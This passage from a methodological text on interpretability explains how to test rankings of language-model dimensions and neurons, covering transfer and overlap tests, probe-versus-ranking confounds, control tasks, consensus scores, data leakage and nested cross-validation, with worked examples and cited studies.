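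For definiteness in GPT-2, one dimension was enough to pass the 95% line, and so were three sets of 25 borrowed from intensifier (0.9400), factuality (0.9325) and synonyms (0.9275). A random set of 25 would have only about a 3% chance of including the decisive dimension. Either that dimension ranks highly for many properties, or other dimensions carry the same information. Deleting it from the borrowed sets would show which explanation is right, because their accuracy would collapse in the first case and hardly change in the second.

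### The overlap test

A simpler test needs no probe. It counts how many dimensions the top k for one property share with the top k for another. If both sets were random, each of the k dimensions in the first would have a k/d chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

k × k/d = k²/d

Two random sets of 25 dimensions, each drawn from the same 768, share 0.8 dimensions on average. They share three or more about 4% of the time, so an overlap of three is notable for one pair chosen in advance, but not as the largest overlap among 45 pairs.

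Karwa and Singh list the ten highest-ranked dimensions in BERT for each of their ten sets. The 45 pairs of lists have seven shared dimensions in total, and random lists would have 5.9 on average. Negation and polarity share one, dimension 96, and two random lists of ten would share one about 12% of the time. Negation's top-ranked dimension, 544, is also on the list for synonyms.

The rankings therefore pick mostly different dimensions for different properties, as a specific ranking should. However, the borrowed dimensions still score well. When transfer is high and overlap is at chance level, the likeliest explanation is redundancy, with the probe finding information about polarity in dimensions that the polarity ranking placed lower. (The transfer test used 25 dimensions per property, so the overlap among ranks 11 to 25 could still be higher.)

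Rankings for two different properties can overlap far more than chance would predict. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 dimensions of a multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes in nine languages and compared the top 100 from each ranking. Two random sets of 100 would share 13 dimensions on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. With ranking by difference in means, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 for number in French shared 70.

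Other ranking methods gave much less overlap in the same comparison, and greedy selection by a Gaussian classifier gave almost none. Spanish and French may still use the same dimensions, because greedy selection tends to take only one of two near-duplicates, and small differences between datasets can decide which one. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of specificity, especially with greedy or L1 rankings. Overlap between properties should also be compared with the overlap between two rankings for the same property computed on different samples.

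In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Antverg and Belinkov found at least the expected overlap between every pair of attributes and languages, and usually more. They suggest that some neurons encode several attributes. But ranking by difference in means favours dimensions with large values, so a few of these could appear in most lists even if they weren't very informative. Standardizing the dimensions before ranking would show whether this is the cause.

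### Why transfer can be low

A specific ranking should produce low transfer, but low transfer can have other causes, the simplest being that k is too small. If a property is spread over hundreds of dimensions, any 25 will do badly, including the property's own top 25. This may explain why MPNet's best borrowed sets scored only 0.6225 on voice and 0.6825 on intensifier, since MPNet needed 263 of voice's own dimensions and 347 of intensifier's to reach the 95% line. Without the accuracy of each property's own top 25, we can't tell whether the borrowed dimensions did worse.

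A property may also be hard to decode from any subset of dimensions. For synonyms in GPT-2, the full probe scores only 0.63, so dimensions chosen for other properties were unlikely to score well. The chance-corrected share accounts for this.

The borrowed set can also perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the property tested. If a ranking's top 25 dimensions are near-duplicates, they will transfer badly to every other property. This would lower the off-diagonal entries and raise the specificity score, so the ranking could look more specific only because its top dimensions are repetitive.

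Two neuroscience studies drew different conclusions from a version of this test. Functional MRI divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and some regions respond most to one kind of picture, such as faces. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues asked whether information about a category exists only in the region that responds most to it. According to *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*, they found that the information extended into areas that respond most to other categories. This high transfer suggested that the brain represents objects by patterns across a wide area. In 2002, Spiridon and Kanwisher reported that the regions that respond most to faces or places were much less useful for telling other kinds of object apart, which suggested that these regions are specialized.

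Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained a computational model of object recognition on six categories of photographs and applied similar analyses to one of its layers. This one model gave results consistent with both studies, so their findings need not imply different kinds of organization in the brain. The same caution applies to language models, where a few high or low entries in a transfer matrix may be compatible with several ways of storing the information.

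### Reusing the dimensions or reusing the probe

In the tests above, researchers reuse the dimensions but train a new probe on them. A much stricter test is to apply an already trained probe to a new property or dataset without changing its weights. The dimensions must then carry the information in the same way in both places. For example, if negation raises dimension 4 and past tense lowers it, a new probe can use dimension 4 to detect tense, but a probe trained on negation would predict tense backwards.

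The properties in Karwa and Singh's data seem to differ in this way. They subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's in each pair and trained a classifier to identify the property from the difference. It chose the correct property out of ten 86.3% of the time. Most of its errors involved synonyms and the control set. A classifier that guessed between these two and got the other eight right would score 90%. Negation and polarity are therefore easy to distinguish in the full representation, even though negation's dimensions are also useful for polarity.

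The stricter test is common in work on false answers. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) asked whether neurons that predict false answers in one domain also do so in others. They followed Gao and colleagues' method in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of six domains, they trained an L1 probe to recognize the model's wrong answers, then applied it unchanged to the other five. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the models.

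| Tested on | Trained on general | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.559 | 0.601 | 0.470 |
| Legal | 0.582 | 0.796 | 0.595 | 0.722 | 0.578 | 0.507 |
| Financial | 0.617 | 0.556 | 0.811 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.508 |
| Science | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.560 | 0.802 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Moral | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.572 | 0.846 | 0.508 |
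| Code | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.494 | 0.523 | 0.530 | 0.585 |

The mean is 0.783 on the diagonal and 0.563 elsewhere, a gap of 0.220, and every model shows a gap of at least 0.16. High transfer would have been desirable here because the property is nominally the same in every domain. The low off-diagonal entries therefore mean that the probes don't generalize. This matters in practice because a detector trained on trivia questions would be of little use for legal or financial ones.

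Vaddi and Vaddi go further and conclude that different domains involve different populations of neurons. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the same neurons may matter in both domains with different weights. In their most extreme result, the probe trained on code in Nemotron 4B scored 0.210 on moral questions. Reversing its output would give 0.790, so the code neurons carry information about wrong answers to moral questions, and a new probe on those neurons should be able to find it.

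Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such below-chance scores as interference between mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that the probe partly detects which answer the model is about to give. The code and moral tasks each have two possible answers. If the model's errors are mostly "yes" answers in one task and "no" answers in the other, a probe that detects "yes" will score above chance in the first and below chance in the second. Scoring the probe separately on "yes" and "no" answers would test this.

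A similar doubt applies to the best transfer in the table, between law and science (0.698 and 0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured logical reasoning, but they are also the only two datasets with four or five answer options, so the probes may have learned something about the format. Format can't fully explain transfer, since the two binary tasks, moral judgment and code, hardly transfer to each other. One could separate the two explanations by asking the science questions without answer options and checking whether law still transfers to them.

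Some entries are also imprecise because the test sets are small, with between 26 and 264 answers. On the smallest, for moral questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on general knowledge scored 0.876 and the one trained on moral questions scored 0.805. With only 26 answers, that difference is weak evidence that the first probe is better.

Training new probes would show whether the selected neurons are specific to a domain or only the probe's weights are. Researchers would train a probe in domain p on the neurons selected in domain q, then compare it with probes trained in p on p's own neurons and on random neurons from the same layers. If q's neurons do as well as p's own and better than random, the domains share neurons and differ only in how a probe should weight them. If q's neurons do no better than random, the selection is specific to q.

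### Removing dimensions instead of borrowing them

Researchers can also fill a transfer matrix by removing q's dimensions and measuring how much worse the results for p become, instead of training a probe on those dimensions alone. If the dimensions are specific to q, the drop in performance should be concentrated on the diagonal, where p = q.

*Targeted probe perturbation* is a score of this kind for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced it, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes it. The method uses texts with several classes, such as biographies of people in different professions, and works as follows:

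1. Train a separate probe on the model's activations for each class.
2. For each class i, select the latents that contribute most to recognizing it.
3. Set those latents to zero and record the drop in accuracy of every class's probe. Let D(i, j) be the drop for class j when the latents for class i are zero.
4. Subtract the average damage to other classes from the average damage to the intended class:

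score = average of D(i, i) − average of D(i, j) over all i ≠ j

Like the masking test by Dalvi and colleagues, the method does not retrain the probes, so it doesn't show whether a new probe could recover the information from other latents. The score measures effects on the probes rather than on the model's output.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests this score and advises against using it. In five runs on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, removing 50 latents gave a mean score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A comparison of single runs would be reliable only if the two autoencoders' scores differed by at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the mean itself. With 500 latents removed, the score was less noisy but fell as the autoencoders trained, which would mean that training made them worse.

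Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, so that the autoencoders' true quality was measurable. The score's rank correlation with how closely the autoencoders had recovered the true features was −0.03 when the test removed the standard ten latents and 0.60 when it removed 500. As a negative control, Chanin computed the score for features that the autoencoders were too small to represent individually, where it should not have tracked quality at all. The correlations were higher for these features, at 0.42 with ten latents and 0.71 with 500.

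These results show that a sensible definition doesn't guarantee a reliable specificity score. They concern the quality of autoencoders, so they don't show that subtracting off-diagonal from diagonal values is a mistake in general. Anyone who proposes a specificity score for rankings should repeat it with different seeds and test it on artificial data in which the specific dimensions are known.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to the model itself. It looks for neurons whose activations in one language, or a small group of languages, differ from those in the rest. While the model runs, it replaces these neurons' values with their average in the other languages, then uses the increase in loss to measure how much worse the model predicts text. Its selectivity score divides the damage to the intended languages by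 the damage to the others, and it compares methods using equal numbers of neurons. Unlike a difference, a ratio can become enormous when the damage to the other languages is close to zero.

The study also shows why it is better to score properties known to be related both separately and as a group. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Changing another 232 neurons, which the method had assigned to Chinese and Japanese together, raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Testing only the first set could wrongly suggest that the model has no neurons specialized for Chinese, and a specificity score that treated Japanese as an unrelated language would have penalized the second set for being shared.

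## Whether the accuracy reflects the ranking or the classifier

All the checks so far judge a ranking by a probe's accuracy, which depends both on which dimensions the ranking selects and on how well the probe can use them. Antverg and Belinkov point out that researchers usually use the same probe to rank dimensions and to evaluate the ranking, so a good score could come from a good ranking or a good probe.

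Invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose probes A and B each produce a ranking, and we test both probes on the top 50 dimensions of both rankings:

| | A's ranking | B's ranking | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Probe B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The usual comparison tests each ranking with its own probe, and A leads by 11 percentage points (0.92 against 0.81). But with the probe held fixed, A's ranking is only 3 points better than B's, so the other 8 points come from the probe. Probe A is more accurate on random dimensions than probe B is on the best dimensions.

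A probe also tends to give higher accuracy to rankings made by similar methods, because both use the same kinds of information. Suppose a dimension averages zero for both singular and plural nouns, but has a standard deviation of 1 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones. A logistic regression would give it a weight near zero and do little better than chance. A Gaussian classifier, which models the spread of each class, would label values beyond ±1.57 as plural and be right 74% of the time. A Gaussian ranking could therefore put this dimension near the top, and a logistic probe's low accuracy would make that look like a mistake.

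Sajjad and colleagues observe that the methods used to evaluate neuron rankings mostly resemble the methods that produced them, and they pass on Antverg and Belinkov's advice to rank with one kind of method and evaluate with another. Karwa and Singh follow this advice only in part, because a fifth of their importance score comes from logistic regression weights and they then evaluate the ranking with a logistic regression.

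In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for dimensions that distinguish AI-written from human text. They selected dimensions with an L1 logistic regression and, separately, by each dimension's own AUROC. The two selections shared only 5 to 19% of their combined dimensions. Blicharz and Grunwald prefer the L1 selection because it performed at least as well with far fewer dimensions for four of six text generators. But they measured performance with another logistic regression, this one with an L2 penalty, which may have favoured the L1 selection.

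Fan and colleagues suspect such a bias in their own comparison on parts of speech, where a linear classifier did better with the ranking by L2 weights than with the one by difference in means. The classifier may favour rankings derived from similar classifiers, but the L2 ranking may also be better, and testing with only one classifier can't distinguish these explanations. With 30 neurons, the classifier scored 0.93 on a ranking by L1 weights and 0.91 on one based on how often a neuron is highly active when the property is present. The L1 ranking's small lead over the difference in means had disappeared by 70 neurons.

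### Two probes and seven rankings

Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier by testing each ranking with two probes. They used multilingual BERT and text in nine languages, labelled for 13 grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, since not every language has every attribute.

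For each combination, they ranked the 768 dimensions in three ways: by average absolute weight in a linear probe, by greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier, and by difference in class means. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for seven rankings in total. They then trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the first k dimensions of each ranking, for k up to 150.

With either probe held fixed, accuracy was generally significantly higher with a ranking than with random dimensions, and higher with random dimensions than with the reversed ranking. On the whole, then, all three methods ranked informative dimensions above uninformative ones.

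Comparisons across probes were much less orderly. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe they used. The other combinations followed one of two patterns:

- The Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own ranking, once k was large enough.
- The linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own ranking.

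Someone who compared only final accuracies in these cases could conclude that a deliberately bad ranking was better than a good one. XLM-R gave very similar results.

Antverg and Belinkov explain the first pattern by memorization. The Gaussian probe seems to memorize individual words and their labels. This helps most with parts of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words belong to small, closed sets and recur often. Most of the part-of-speech combinations do follow the first pattern.

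The second pattern arises when few or none of the informative dimensions are normally distributed. The Gaussian probe then fits the wrong distribution to the data, and its accuracy can fall as k grows, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe doesn't assume normality and was more stable.

### Why a probe can prefer another method's ranking

For small k, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own, though one might expect each probe to do best with its own ranking. As k grew, the linear probe came to do better with its own.

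This is probably because a linear probe's weights measure what each dimension contributes when all 768 are present, and a dimension can contribute something different in a set of ten. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, a ranking by linear weights might put x₂ first, although x₂ is useless alone. Greedy selection tests each dimension alone and picks x₁, then adds x₂ because subtracting it from x₁ removes the noise.

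Greedy selection becomes less reliable as the subset grows. It tests every single dimension but a shrinking share of the larger subsets, and it can't undo an early choice. The Gaussian method also tends to pass over informative dimensions that aren't normally distributed, because adding them doesn't improve its own classifier. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian method finds a few very informative dimensions and misses many other informative ones.

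This is stronger evidence for the Gaussian ranking than its success with its own probe, because here it did better with a probe that should favour the other ranking. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) follows the set-up of Gurnee and colleagues to make a similar comparison, between rankings by logistic-regression weights and by difference in means, when concepts are correlated. The logistic ranking was better for the smallest subsets, but the difference in means generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. In Fan and colleagues' data, by contrast, the L2 ranking stayed ahead. Which ranking is better therefore depends on k, the data and the probe.

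### Control tasks and selectivity

The usual way to measure how much a probe memorizes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but makes the labels meaningless. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
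2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same type of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on test sentences.
4. Subtract this from its accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No grammatical rule predicts the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing the tag of each. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with these results:

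| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it is far better at memorizing arbitrary ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, a popular way of restraining such networks, did not reliably help.

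Antverg and Belinkov used the same measure to support their explanation of the first pattern. In all their combinations, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one beyond a certain k, whichever ranking it used.

A control task works only if its random labels depend on something that recurs in both the training and test data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends control tasks but describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. If every input were unique and had its own random label, memorizing the training data would not help on the test data. Control accuracy would stay at chance, so selectivity would only be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

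*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a task with two equally common answers, average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This result rules out some errors in the procedure but doesn't measure how much the probe could gain from a shortcut. Assigning a random label to each of Karwa and Singh's sentences would have the same limitation. A more useful control for their data would give all sentences of the same length the same random label, which would show how easily the probe can use length.

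*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) chooses its controls to address the likely shortcut. It uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position remains informative. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so their accuracy must depend on more than position.

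### What selectivity corrects when comparing subsets

Selectivity can show that one subset outperforms another partly because it makes words easier to recognize. Suppose a probe for tense scores 0.90 on the top-k subset and 0.80 on random dimensions, with control accuracies of 0.60 and 0.50 respectively. Selectivity is 0.30 for both, so the top-k subset's 10-point lead in accuracy disappears.

Even so, the ranking may be better than random. The top-ranked dimensions may carry more information about both tense and word identity, in which case the word-identity information would raise control accuracy and lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's results show that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because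 word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks by questioning the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A representation that identifies words already contains most of what the control task needs. The study's own method trains a prompt that makes the language model name the label. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would make it the worst probe in the comparison, but another test in the same study indicated the opposite.

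Selectivity also depends on k. A linear probe can usually fit random binary labels perfectly for only about 2k distinct words, or 20 words for k = 10 and 300 for k = 150. Control accuracy therefore tends to rise with k regardless of the ranking, so selectivities are comparable only between subsets of the same size.

Selectivity also doesn't correct for a probe that can't use the information. If a Gaussian probe fails because the dimensions aren't normally distributed, subtracting its control accuracy won't show what a better probe would have found. And a word-based control doesn't correct for a confound such as sentence length.

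One alternative is to measure how hard the labels are to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorizing a random tag for each word takes many bits, even if the probe ends up accurate. Without any tuning, the measure gave sensible results even with a large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Keeping all occurrences of a word on the same side of the train-test split addresses memorization more directly.

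### Crossing rankings with probes

The general remedy is to test every ranking with every probe, as Antverg and Belinkov did:

1. Compute each ranking from the training data.
2. Train each type of probe on the top k dimensions of each ranking and on random subsets of the same size, for several values of k.
3. Compare rankings only when they use the same probe.
4. Compare probes only when they use the same dimensions, preferably from a ranking that neither probe produced.

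If one ranking gives the highest accuracy with every probe, the probe's quality can't explain its lead. If the best ranking changes with the probe, the rankings probably contain different kinds of information. Any claim about which is best should then specify the probe, as in "best for a linear probe at k = 20", because the data don't support calling one the "best ranking" overall.

Antverg and Belinkov's full design produced 327,600 accuracies for multilingual BERT alone, from seven rankings, two probes, 150 subset sizes and 156 combinations. A smaller study could use five or six subset sizes and still separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier. It should include at least one probe that differs from all the ranking methods, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, because two linear probes with different penalties would miss mostly the same information.

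### Scoring a ranking by its agreement with others

Fan and colleagues avoid the choice of probe by scoring a ranking on how well it agrees with others. They assume that neurons found by several different methods are more likely to be informative. Their first measure, AvgOverlap, compares a method's top s neurons with those of each other method. For two sets S₁ and S₂, the overlap is

o(S₁, S₂) = number of neurons in both / number of neurons in either

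AvgOverlap is the mean of this overlap across all the other methods. The second measure, NeuronVote, takes order into account. Each of the other methods gives the most points to its top neuron and fewer to each neuron further down its ranking. The s neurons with the most points form a consensus set, and the score of the method being evaluated is its overlap with that set.

For example, let s = 2 and suppose three methods choose dimensions (4, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 2), each listed with the higher-ranked dimension first. A fourth method that chooses (4, 1) has overlaps of 1, 1 and 1/3, so its AvgOverlap is 0.78. In the vote, dimension 4 gets five points, dimension 1 gets three and dimension 2 gets one. The consensus set is therefore {4, 1}, and the fourth method's NeuronVote score is 1.

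Fan and colleagues applied both measures to six methods, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for parts of speech in three layers of BERT:

| Ranking method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net weights | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap of high activation with the property | 0.156 | 0.365 |
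| Greedy Gaussian selection | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The difference in means scored highest and was also the most consistent across layers and in two other models. This is some evidence in its favour, since it uses no classifier and still selected many of the same neurons as the L1 and elastic-net probes. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that the top 100 dimensions of their three rankings overlapped more than expected by chance in every combination they tested.

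The Gaussian method's last place is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues link it to the finding that the Gaussian method memorizes, but that is a fault in the Gaussian probe and not necessarily in its ranking. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe also did better with the Gaussian ranking for small subsets, which are the sizes these agreement scores cover. The Gaussian ranking's low overlap may also come from greedy selection, which avoids near-duplicates.

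### When methods agree on the same error

Agreement is evidence of quality only if the methods would make different mistakes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the consensus. If one of the six methods had an exact duplicate among the other five, the duplicate alone would add 0.2 to its AvgOverlap, and the highest score in the table is only 0.269. Three of the six methods rank by the weights of a linear probe and differ only in the penalty. Fan and colleagues suggest including many diverse methods and checking the overlap of each pair, which would reveal a lobby.

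Methods that look different can also share a bias. In the toy table, the difference in means, L1 weights and L2 weights all rank dimension 4 above dimension 1, but only because dimension 4 has a larger scale, which standardizing would remove. An error in the data is worse, because all methods use the same labels. For example, if negated sentences are always longer, every method may agree on dimensions that track sentence length.

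*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of misplaced agreement in larger models. The paper compares ways of ranking weight-matrix rows, each of which produces one output value, in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It evaluates a ranking by setting the lowest-ranked rows to zero and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

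In the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B, three rankings based on the size of weights or activations had an average overlap of about 0.72. Rankings that trace the model's output back to its components agreed slightly less, at 0.63 to 0.68. Two random selections of 30% of the rows would overlap by about 0.18. But removing the 30% of rows ranked least important from the whole model raised perplexity to 139,874 for one activation-based ranking and 360,083 for a ranking that combines weights and activations, compared with 98 and 830 for two of the tracing methods. The rankings that agreed most in the attention layers were therefore far worse at identifying unimportant rows.

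Agreement between the two tracing methods was still useful. Removing only the rows that both placed in the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, although part of this improvement may come from removing fewer rows. But some rows the methods disagreed on were also informative, and a selection built from rows that one method chose and the other did not did better than the combined ranking.

Researchers also use agreement between rankings to choose neurons. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to emotions in a vision-language model by combining several rankings in a points vote. One ranking uses the difference between the emotion's mean and the neutral mean, and another uses the difference between the emotion's mean and the overall mean. These two are so closely related that their agreement adds little evidence. The study then chooses how many neurons to keep by testing a classifier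 on separate validation data, so the selection doesn't rely on agreement alone. That classifier still needs the same checks as any other probe, including a comparison with random neurons and a second type of classifier.

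## Leakage, sampling error and unstable rankings

Testing a ranking with several probes doesn't help if the test sentences have already influenced the ranking. These checks use data to rank the dimensions, choose k and measure accuracy. Using the same sentences for more than one of these steps usually makes accuracy look too high, an error known as leakage, selection bias or double dipping. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* distinguishes a severe form, in which features are selected using the whole dataset, from a milder form, in which they are selected on training data but the validation cases are used to pick the best subset. Karwa and Singh's stopping rule is an example of the milder form because it uses test accuracy to choose k.

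### A ranking made from noise

To calculate how large the severe form can be, suppose a representation has 768 independent dimensions, none of which carries any information about a property, and a researcher has 100 sentences with each label. The researcher ranks the dimensions by the difference between class means on all 200 sentences and keeps the top 25.

If each dimension has a standard deviation of 1, the difference in means has a standard error of √(2/100) = 0.141. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives a z-score. The 25 largest of 768 absolute z-scores all exceed about 2.1 and average about 2.5. Each selected dimension therefore seems to separate the classes by 2.5 × 0.141 = 0.35 standard deviations. Together, 25 such dimensions separate them by about √25 × 0.35 = 1.8 standard deviations, so a probe would label Φ(1.8/2), or about 81%, of these sentences correctly, even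 though its true accuracy is 50%.

Splitting the data after the ranking removes little of the error. The selected dimensions differ between the classes across the whole dataset, so on average they differ in the same direction in any part of it, including the test sentences. The table compares splitting after the ranking with splitting before it and with using all the sentences for every step, assuming each split holds out 20% of the sentences for testing.

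| Sentences per label | No split | Split after ranking | Split before ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

These figures assume normally distributed dimensions, equal variances and a simple probe that weights each dimension by its difference in means. A logistic regression that fits 25 weights to 160 sentences would do slightly worse. Correlation between dimensions usually reduces the inflation, because 25 dimensions that share one chance difference help the probe less than 25 with independent chance differences.

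With 100 sentences per label, this worthless ranking would pass every check described so far if the train/test split came after the ranking. Accuracy rises from 0.66 at k = 5 to 0.77 at k = 25 and 0.85 at k = 100, which looks like an ordinary accuracy curve. Random subsets stay at 0.5, and the lowest-ranked dimensions score at or below chance. Dimensions ranked for an unrelated property score 0.5, so the ranking seems specific to its property. The only warning sign is that the full probe, which involves no selection, scores about 0.5.

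Karwa and Singh don't describe splitting the data before ranking the dimensions, and their below-chance scores are what one would expect without such a split. But they have 1,000 sentences per label, so leakage could raise the accuracy of 25 uninformative dimensions only to about 0.59. It can't explain accuracies above 0.9, and it matters mainly for synonyms and the control set.

### Tumours and brain scans

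Geneticists encountered this problem more than two decades ago, when studies reported that two or three genes could classify tumours almost without error. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalysed two of the datasets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. One contained activity levels for 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. When they selected three genes using all the samples and then cross-validated the classifier, the error was 6.5%. When they repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation, the error was about 15%, even with eight or more genes.

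They also shuffled the labels so that no gene could be informative, then selected genes by recursive feature elimination, which accounts for a fifth of Karwa and Singh's importance score. With 128 selected genes, the uncorrected error was close to zero. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, roughly the error expected from guessing with classes of 40 and 22.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated the same error with brain scans. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each one was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels that responded differently to any two conditions across all the scanning runs, then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the object category and the task with more than 90% accuracy,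 but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers.

Selecting the voxels on separate data reduced accuracy to chance for the random numbers and for the task, and to about 75% for the category. Leakage had therefore exaggerated a real category effect and produced a false task effect. Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis in which the selection was not independent of the result.

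A strict significance threshold during selection doesn't solve the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. They found a difference significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses such a threshold to find neurons that respond differently to original and AI-written prose. It divides a significance level of 0.001 by the number of neurons, 98,304, then ranks the neurons by effect size and examines the top 500. The correction reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a difference. But the largest observed effects are still partly due to chance, so their true size has to be measured on new text.

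### Nested cross-validation

With plenty of data, the remedy is a fixed three-way split: one part to rank dimensions and train probes, one to choose k, and one to measure accuracy. With less data, nested cross-validation allows every sentence to contribute to the final measurement:

1. Group related sentences together, and divide the groups into five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the remaining groups into five inner folds.
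3. For each inner fold, standardize and rank the dimensions using the other four. Train probes there on all dimensions and on the top k for each candidate k, then measure their accuracy on the inner fold.
4. Average the accuracies over the inner folds, and choose the smallest k that meets the criterion.
5. Standardize and rank again, using everything outside the outer fold. Train the top-k probe, the full probe and any random, bottom-k or borrowed subsets on the same data.
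6. Measure all these probes once on the outer fold.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds, and average the results.

Nested cross-validation with five folds in each loop takes 30 rankings, 25 in the inner loops and five in the outer one. The five outer rankings and their values of k may differ, so the nested accuracy estimates how well the whole procedure works. Researchers who want a single ranking to publish can run the procedure once on all the data and report the nested accuracy as that ranking's expected performance.

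The two sentences of a pair must stay in one group, for the reasons given under bottom-k controls. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) reports that 12% of the papers examined, and possibly another 36%, made the general mistake of treating related observations as independent.

Groups may need to be larger than pairs. Karwa and Singh found it hard to stop their generating model from producing repetitive sentences, so different pairs may be near-duplicates. The same sentence can also appear in the sets for several properties. Their prompt gives "The box is on the counter" as the first sentence in its examples of both negation and tense. For the transfer test, all versions of such a sentence should go in the same fold, whichever property they illustrate.

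### Tests for each comparison

Researchers need a paired test to compare two probes on the same test sentences. The usual one is McNemar's test, which uses only the sentences that exactly one probe gets right. Let b be the number that only the full probe gets right and c the number that only the top-k probe gets right. If the probes are equally accurate, each of these sentences is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as b to c.

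Suppose the full probe scores 0.97 and the top-k probe 0.95 on 400 sentences, so that b − c = 8. The same two accuracies can give very different p-values:

| b | c | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.22 |

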